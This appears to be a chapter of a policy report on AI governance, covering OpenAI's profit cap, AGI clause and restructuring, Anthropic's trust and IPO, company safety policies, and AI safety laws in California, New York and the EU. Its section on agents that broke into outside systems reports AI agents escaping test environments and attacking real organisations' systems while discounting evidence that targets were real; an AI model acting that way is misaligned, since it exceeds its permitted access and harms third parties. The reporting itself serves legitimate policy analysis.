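By then the cap no longer looked remote. If the first investors had bought in when OpenAI was worth $3 billion, their stake would have grown 100-fold once the company was worth about $300 billion, ignoring dilution from new shares. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025 and $500 billion in October, although nobody had announced AGI.

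### Microsoft and the AGI clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to later technology once the nonprofit's board decided that OpenAI had achieved AGI. As with the profit cap, Microsoft gave up little by agreeing to this if AGI was far off.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through its later versions. In 2023 the companies agreed to count OpenAI as having reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Information reported this definition in December 2024. Profits are easier to check than whether a machine outperforms humans at most work, but they are a poor measure of its abilities. A popular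 product could earn $100 billion without being AGI, and a company could build AGI long before earning that much. The change protected Microsoft, since OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year.

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their AGI clause in October 2025, after months of speculation about tensions over AGI (Ticong, 2025, *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*). An independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI. Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI, so a declaration would no longer cut off its access to the most valuable technology. A declaration would still affect Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, its exclusive rights and its access to confidential research methods.

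In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. Two months later they dropped the AGI clause. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider.

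The companies said they wanted simplicity, flexibility and certainty. This is believable because, if AGI had seemed close, a large sum for each company would have depended on a vague definition that a court might have had to settle. But OpenAI gave up a right that would have been most valuable if its founders were correct about AI. In return, it got immediate benefits, including new sales channels and a limit on its payments. Both companies therefore gained from trading the clause away.

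### The board against the staff

The OpenAI nonprofit's control of the company was meant to matter most when profit and safety conflicted. Under the 2019 rules, only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors signed documents acknowledging that OpenAI's duty to its charter came before their returns.

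On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board and received almost no warning. It offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

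The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. The company's value lay largely in its staff, and another company was ready to hire them. Investors with no votes could therefore still put great pressure on the board.

It is less clear whether the directors acted because they thought AI was dangerous. A law firm that later reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If the directors had pointed to a specific danger, more staff might have supported them.

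### How OpenAI replaced the cap

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that it wanted to turn the company into a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI's nonprofit parent would have held shares but lost control. Investors' terms made the change hard to avoid. Those who invested in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years, and the Japanese company SoftBank could reduce its 2025 investment to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

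OpenAI said that investors supplying so much capital needed ordinary shares. Altman added in May 2025 that the cap on investors' profits had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not with many strong competitors.

Critics, including former employees, replied that competition was one of the dangers the original promises were meant to address. In 2019 OpenAI had said that it would merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that made it hard to put safety first. The critics have the better argument here, since competition could not excuse dropping promises that OpenAI had made with a race in mind. But they did not show how OpenAI could have raised the money on the old terms.

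The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, had the power to challenge the plan. After talks with them, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI completed the restructuring, or *recapitalisation*, in October. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company and Microsoft about 27%.

The new shares changed the outcomes under which the nonprofit would receive money. Suppose the investors' caps under the old system added up to $100 billion, the figure in the 2023 agreement, and the nonprofit received nothing until the company had paid investors that full amount. Later investors would raise the total, but the pattern would be the same.

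| Profits paid out over the company's life | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | $26 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit foundation does better with shares than with its old claim if total profits stay below about $135 billion, and worse if they go above that. Someone who expects AI to be an ordinary business could reasonably call the recapitalisation generous, because it immediately gave the foundation a stake worth about $130 billion, while someone who expects AI to transform the economy would say the foundation gave up most of what it was due. The foundation also received a right to extra shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which restores an unspecified part of the old claim.

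The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the change on several conditions:

- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must not sit on the company's board.

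The last condition addressed an obvious weakness in the foundation's oversight of the company. When the change took effect, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. By late 2026, new share sales had reduced the foundation's stake to 22.5%, but its power to appoint directors doesn't depend on how much it owns.

### Musk's lawsuit

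Elon Musk, a co-founder who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and others had turned a charity into a business for their own benefit. OpenAI (2026) said in a court filing that Musk had also asked the judge to stop the restructuring because the attorneys general might never approve it, and that the judge had refused.

The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Musk wanted Altman removed from the board and the for-profit structure undone, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He also sought up to $134 billion. OpenAI's lawyers said that his donations had come without conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*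 (2026).

On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had missed a three-year time limit for suing, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

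Time limits on lawsuits can make promises about a distant future hard to enforce. A company can loosen such a promise in small steps over many years, and a donor who waits to see how much the promise was worth may lose the right to sue. Musk was also a poor plaintiff to test the principle because he owned a competing AI company. The attorneys general had no such conflict and won conditions that Musk's suit did not.

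### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They left investors' profits uncapped and instead gave outsiders a say over the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a design in which five trustees would choose one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The trustees would also get advance notice of certain major decisions. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as financially disinterested and says the trust should help the company address the unusual challenges of transformative AI.

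An investor who thought the stakes were low also had little to fear from the trust. If AI proved to be an ordinary product, the trustees would have few reasons to interfere with its sale. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, though the trust agreement is not public, so outsiders can't check exactly how that would work.

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the trust had chosen a majority of its directors. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted that one of those directors stepped down in May, leaving three chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that the seat was still empty in early October. The chief executive could break a tied vote, so until the trustees filled the seat, the company's managers had an advantage over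 the trustees who were supposed to oversee them.

Kingston also worried about who the trustees were. Two of the original five, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, had worked on catastrophic risks from AI, and both had left. When Kingston wrote, the only trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank and Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman. Kingston thought they might understand foreign policy and economic disruption better than the danger of losing control of AI, though he noted that Bernanke had endorsed a book warning that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs became the fourth trustee in October.

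Anthropic changed the balance of power again when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, and a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days; the trust's share never expires.

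Anthropic's founders wanted protection from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Supervoting power may also protect the company's mission, because public shareholders can't vote to abandon it. But it gives the founders more power over the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. He considers the trustees suited to running a company well but not to judging AI safety.

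Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic must balance their interests against a public benefit, but demand was strong. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the shares sold for $83 and closed at $88.91 on 20 November, and that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale. At the offer price, the whole company was worth roughly $1.4 trillion.

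### Safety policies as if-then commitments

AI companies also made contingent promises about how they would develop their models. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy with levels of precaution modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. For example, if tests showed that a model could substantially help someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to protect the model from theft and block dangerous answers, or pause if it could not do so in time. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to adopt such policies.

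People who disagreed about the danger could all support such an *if-then commitment*. A manager who doubted that models would ever become dangerous expected never to have to act on the promise, while a worried colleague expected it to take effect within a few years.

A commitment to apply stricter safeguards to more dangerous models first took effect at Anthropic in May 2025. The company could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards. Days earlier, however, it had narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Two months later, OpenAI applied its own stricter safeguards to a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer.

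Both companies also made their commitments less binding. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the decision, and check that relaxing the rules would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what others did. It now separates the precautions it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and publishes regular reports on risk. It would consider delaying its work if it were leading AI development and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

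Anthropic gave three main reasons. Tests had not produced the clear answers the policy assumed, governments had not followed with rules for everyone, and if one careful company stopped, less careful ones would set the pace. The last reason is consistent with a high estimate of the danger. Even a manager who puts the risk at 20% might refuse to pause if competitors would carry on, because the pause would remove only a small share of that risk. Pausing has also become more expensive. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion, and a company with commitments that large can't easily stop selling new models.

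But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and it expected them to become more capable. Chris Painter of the AI testing organisation METR warned that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever triggering an alarm. A promise to stop only if others stop also gives no company a reason to stop first. Mowshowitz reads the October 2026 share filing as confirming the change, because Anthropic offers to host outside evaluators but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Companies wrote these policies and could rewrite them on their own, at least until some legislatures began to require large developers to publish them.

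### Do the clauses survive as the outcome gets closer?

This history suggests that founders may be able to obtain contingent clauses for little in return while the outcome seems remote, but that the parties renegotiate them once it seems near. The profit cap, the AGI clause and Anthropic's promise to pause all fit this hypothesis. In the earlier example, the cap's expected cost to the low-estimate investor would rise 1,000-fold if that investor's probability rose from 0.01% to 10%. Existing investors cannot simply walk away from the cap, but a company that keeps needing money must also satisfy new investors, who can refuse the old terms.

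Another explanation is that OpenAI faced competition and needed capital. In 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars, and by 2025 it was raising $40 billion in one round. It might have had to drop the cap even if AGI had still looked decades away. The two explanations are hard to separate, since investors offered such sums largely because they had come to expect more from AI.

The clauses about control are harder to explain with the hypothesis. OpenAI's foundation can still appoint and remove the company's directors, and Anthropic's trust gained power as the company's value rose. This may be partly because investors are used to having little say. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, an arrangement that usually leaves founders with most of the votes. Investors who trust the founders to make money may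 not mind giving up votes, whereas a profit cap costs them more as success becomes more likely.

Who had to agree to a change also matters. Anthropic could revise its safety policy alone, and OpenAI and Microsoft could trade away the AGI clause for other benefits. But OpenAI could not remove the nonprofit's control without facing two attorneys general, who owned no shares and answered to voters. The hypothesis therefore seems right about promises that the interested parties can change among themselves, and weaker where an outsider can object. The evidence comes from only two companies, and there is no public record of the foundation's safety committee or Anthropic's trustees blocking a profitable release.

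## AI safety law: from liability to disclosure

OpenAI and Anthropic could relax their safety policies in 2025 and 2026 because they had written those policies themselves. California's legislature has tried twice to put such promises into law, both times with a bill written by state senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. SB 53, which he signed a year later, mainly requires them to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents.

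### The two bills clause by clause

The table compares two California bills, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Both measure a model by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that took over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train, or of expensive modified versions | Developers of models that took over 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million a year |
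| Harm threshold | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or unsupervised AI | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to stop training and every copy they control | No requirement |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; no release if the risk of such harm is unreasonable | No duty of care; developers must follow their own plan and not mislead people |
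| Published safety plan | Must be good enough to meet the duty of care | Must cover ten topics, but the developer sets the standards |
| Outside checks | Independent audit every year from 2026 | No audit; developers describe how they use outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of serious harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; most categories require actual harm |
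| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on these risks | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 and SB 53 differ most on liability. Under SB 1047, a developer could not have defended itself merely by showing that it had followed its own plan. A court would also have considered how good the plan was and how it compared with the plans of companies with similar models. Under SB 53, a company that honestly publishes a weak plan and follows it has complied. It can also weaken the plan later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 allows changes like Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause.

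Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own safety policy. Before the law took effect in 2026, such a company risked little more than its reputation.

California already protected any employee who reported a breach of the law. SB 53's whistleblower clause adds protection for reporting a serious danger that breaks no law, but only for staff who work on risk. It does not cover an engineer in another role who notices something dangerous but legal. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces this narrow definition of who is covered to late amendments.

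### The argument over SB 1047

Supporters of SB 1047 based their arguments mostly on a high estimate of the stakes. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, said in a California State Senate press release that the veto was a gamble with public safety because catastrophic threats might appear quickly. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill for similar reasons. Someone who shared their values but expected years of warning could still have preferred to wait.

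Some opponents argued from a low estimate of the stakes. Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman, complained that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers to human survival and neglected present harms such as deepfakes. If she had accepted Calvin's estimate, she could hardly have objected to the bill's priorities, even if she still worried about deepfakes.

The objection about open models, which anyone can download and alter, depended partly on how high people thought the stakes were. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that the bill would discourage companies from releasing such models. The shutdown clause threatened them less than some critics feared, because it covered only copies that the developer controlled. The duty of care was a bigger problem because it extended to many copies that other people had modified. A developer would have had to judge, before release, what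 strangers might do with its model. A person who valued open research might accept that burden if they put the risk at 20%, but probably not if they put it at 0.12%.

Andrew Ng, another well-known AI researcher, wanted the law to regulate uses instead of models. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a bomb. Regulating uses is a reasonable way to deal with biased hiring software. It works less well if the danger is a model that is stolen before it is sold, or one that acts against its developer's wishes, because no customer has yet chosen a use. Two people could therefore agree on the size of the risk but disagree about how much regulating uses would reduce it.

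OpenAI, one of many Silicon Valley opponents of the California bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*), argued that the federal government should regulate AI because of its importance for national security. People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe often want national rules too, so preferring federal law doesn't imply a low estimate of the stakes. But Congress was not close to passing a law in 2024, so the practical choice was between a state law and no law, and the harm from having no law depends on how high the stakes are.

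Newsom agreed with the bill's supporters about the danger. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and rejected the view that California had no role. He objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. Small, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, he wrote, and a law that ignored them could make the public feel safer than it was. The bill would also apply strict standards to even basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether it was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

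These reasons don't fully explain why Newsom later signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and excludes small companies from most of its duties. One explanation is that a poor measure of danger matters less when it triggers only paperwork. Another is that industry objected much less to SB 53. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported SB 1047, replied to the veto line by line in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He argued that the bill's required safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, publishing it and following it. SB 53 kept those requirements.

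### What the compromise removed

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group whose leaders included Li. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener built SB 53 around those recommendations. The newsletter calls the bill a weaker sequel to SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

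Legislators then narrowed SB 53 further. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they made concessions to opponents by dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raising the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and removing the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer. A state department will instead recommend changes to the legislature each year. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

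Disagreement about the stakes does not easily explain the loss of audits, because both the *AI 2027* and the "normal technology" forecasters supported them. An audit costs little next to the revenue of a company large enough to be covered, and it is useful for checking ordinary promises as well as catastrophic risks. The Illinois legislature brought audits back by passing, with broad support, a bill that requires annual independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, June 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

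### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law changed in the same direction as California's, but within a single bill. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

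The RAISE Act amendments, which New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, copied most of California's definitions and duties. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The final law is still stricter than California's in a few ways. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, and large developers must register and disclose their main owners. A new state office can write regulations, including extra reporting requirements. This power is closer to the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure than anything in SB 53 is, because officials can respond to new evidence without waiting for legislators to vote.

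The office hired its first full-time employee in September 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office has opened registration and that the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Federal opponents of these laws have tried to block them through *pre-emption*, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. An attempt to add pre-emption to that year's defence bill also failed.

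On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome" national standard and created a task force to sue states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's complaint about "50 discordant" state standards. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that a White House official was still arguing in September 2026 that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy. By late November, SB 53 remained in force and New York was registering developers.

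A company could want one national rule whether it thought the danger was large or small. The complaint that state laws form a patchwork has some merit, since a developer now faces a 15-day reporting deadline in California, a 72-hour reporting deadline in New York and audits in Illinois. The states have reduced the problem by sharing definitions. California and New York can also let companies meet some reporting duties by complying with an equivalent federal rule, if one is adopted.

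The parties' estimates matter more when they discuss what Congress should replace state law with. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find violations. An advocate who thinks the danger is large could support a strict national law but oppose one that copied SB 53 and stopped states from going further.

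### The European Union's threshold and powers

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places extra duties on general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning risk from the most capable models that could spread widely through the European market. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Engineers often estimate training operations as

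6 × N × D,

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of word fragments it trained on. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, had 405 billion adjustable values and trained on about 15.6 trillion word fragments. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the model is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

The threshold only creates a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model based on its abilities or number of users. This partly answers Newsom's objection that size is a poor guide to danger.

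Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

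Suppose a company with revenue of $20 billion a year has spent $1 billion on computing to train a model. The table shows the largest fine it could face for one violation.

| Law | First violation | Later violation |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | $100 million | $300 million |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, before amendment | $10 million | $30 million |
| RAISE Act, final | $1 million | $3 million |
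| EU AI Act | $600 million | $600 million |

The company would earn $1 million in about 26 minutes. A fine that small won't deter it from releasing a profitable model early, though a public lawsuit might. SB 1047's fines would have applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, while European fines can apply before anyone is hurt.

### Agents that broke into outside systems

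The first serious test of these laws came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments, reached the open internet and attacked other organisations' systems (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

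SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, and Wiener called that a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definitions explain why. A critical safety incident must fit one of four descriptions:

- Someone gains access to a model's internal values, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
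- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A break-in that hurts nobody and involves no deception fits none of them. Anthropic's four incidents appear to fall outside the law for the same reason.

SB 1047 would probably have covered the break-ins. It would have required a company to report within 72 hours if a model's unrequested behaviour, or a critical failure of technical controls, demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The company could have argued that a few break-ins did not increase that risk, but it would have had to make that argument to the attorney general, who could have asked for its full safety plan.

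By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). In early December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to the tests because it exempts research. The exemption covers testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic could say that they had intended to run simulations, and the Commission could answer that the models had attacked real systems. If the companies are right, the Commission's powers are weakest before release, when a party with a high estimate of the stakes would worry about the most capable models. SB 53 partly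 covers that period, because it requires large developers to give the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

### Is disclosure enough?

People who think the danger is large can reasonably complain that a published plan doesn't stop a catastrophe. The break-even formula shows why both sides can accept a disclosure law that leaves one of them badly exposed. Suppose such a law costs $50 million and removes 0.1% of the risk of a $100 trillion loss, while a law with audits, liability and a power to block releases costs $10 billion and removes 5%.

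| | Cost | Expected benefit at 0.12% | Expected benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law | $50 million | $120 million | $20 billion |
| Stronger law | $10 billion | $6 billion | $1 trillion |

Both parties should support the disclosure law, but the party with the lower estimate of the stakes should refuse the stronger law. If the legislature passes only what both accept, the party with the higher estimate gets about 2% of the protection it wanted.

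Defenders of disclosure reply that it produces the evidence on which stronger rules depend. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, makes a related case in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In the example, suppose disclosure creates a one-in-ten chance that legislators will pass the stronger law in time when they otherwise would not. For the high-estimate party, that chance is worth about $100 billion, five times the direct benefit. The reply is therefore strong if warning signs come early, companies have to report them and legislators act on them. Calvin feared that the first clear sign would be the catastrophe itself, in which case the reply fails.

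The record so far supports only part of the reply, that the break-ins changed minds. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to expand the safeguards in SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, seven weeks after Anthropic's first disclosure, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend outside evaluation of models, independent checks on safety plans and wider incident reporting. He also asked how to require a "kill switch", an idea from SB 1047, which he had vetoed. But SB 53's incident rules did not produce the evidence, because they did not cover the break-ins. The companies disclosed them voluntarily, and a less open company might not have.

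Published plans have been more useful because they let outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own plan required. OpenAI denied this and said the wording of its plan was ambiguous. The dispute also shows a weakness, because a company that can be fined for breaking a clear promise has a reason to write vague ones.

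The public knows very little about what companies have reported to state governments. California exempts individual incident reports from its public records law and does not have to publish anonymised summaries until January 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later. Secrecy can protect information that would help an attacker, but it also prevents outside researchers from using the reports to revise their estimates. Even if the reports stay confidential, regulators could share them with each other. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states do this through a platform that financial regulators already use.

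California's choices may matter elsewhere too, as Scott Singer, Jon Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), from the Governor of California, describes a proposal to place independent verifiers inside AI companies. The verifiers could check whether a company had followed its plan, which would address much of the complaint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, but they could not strengthen a weak plan.

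On 18 November the state published recommendations that go beyond disclosure. They would let officials order the immediate shutdown of an AI system they consider dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but it would have let the developers set the conditions for a shutdown in their safety plans. The new proposal needs the legislature's approval.

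## Emergency powers over AI

On 12 June 2026, five months before California proposed its shutdown power, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two of the world's most capable AI models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Two weeks later the government let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July.

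Emergency powers are the hardest precaution for the parties to agree on. People with high estimates of the stakes fear that a danger will arrive faster than a legislature can act. People with low estimates expect few real emergencies, so they worry more about officials misusing the power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, predicts that a choke point designed with good intentions will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it.

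Some people with high estimates of AI's stakes fear both dangerous models and presidential abuse of power over them. Adam Conner leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. In the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. He also imagines a president secretly giving one party's campaign early access to a new model before an election.

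The break-even formula shows how a high estimate can count against a precaution. Suppose a power to halt AI models costs $100 billion in false alarms and removes 10% of the risk of a $100 trillion loss, as in the earlier example. If there is also a chance *a* that officials will seriously abuse the power, causing harm M, the break-even probability becomes

p* = (C + aM)/(rL).

| What abuse would mean | Chance of abuse | Harm | Break-even probability |
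|---|---|---|---|
| AI is an ordinary tool, and officials use the power to favour friends | 5% | $1 trillion | 1.5% |
| AI lets whoever controls it hold on to political power | 5% | $50 trillion | 26% |
| The same, but with strong checks on officials | 0.5% | $50 trillion | 3.5% |

Someone who puts the danger at 20% should accept the power in the first and third cases but refuse it in the second. Even if the checks made the power half as effective, the break-even probability would only rise to 7%. Someone who puts the danger at 0.12% should refuse in every case. The checks matter more for people who expect AI to be more powerful.

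### What the legal tools permit

Congress has never passed a law for stopping a dangerous AI model. Presidents have instead borrowed powers that Congress wrote for other purposes.

| Tool | What it permits | Main limit when applied to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Making companies fill government orders first; collecting information from industry | No clear power to stop a release |
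| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Blocking transactions that involve foreign interests, after the president declares an emergency over a foreign threat | Cannot block "informational materials" |
| Export controls | Requiring a licence to send technology abroad or release it to a foreigner in the United States | Using a model remotely may not count as an export |
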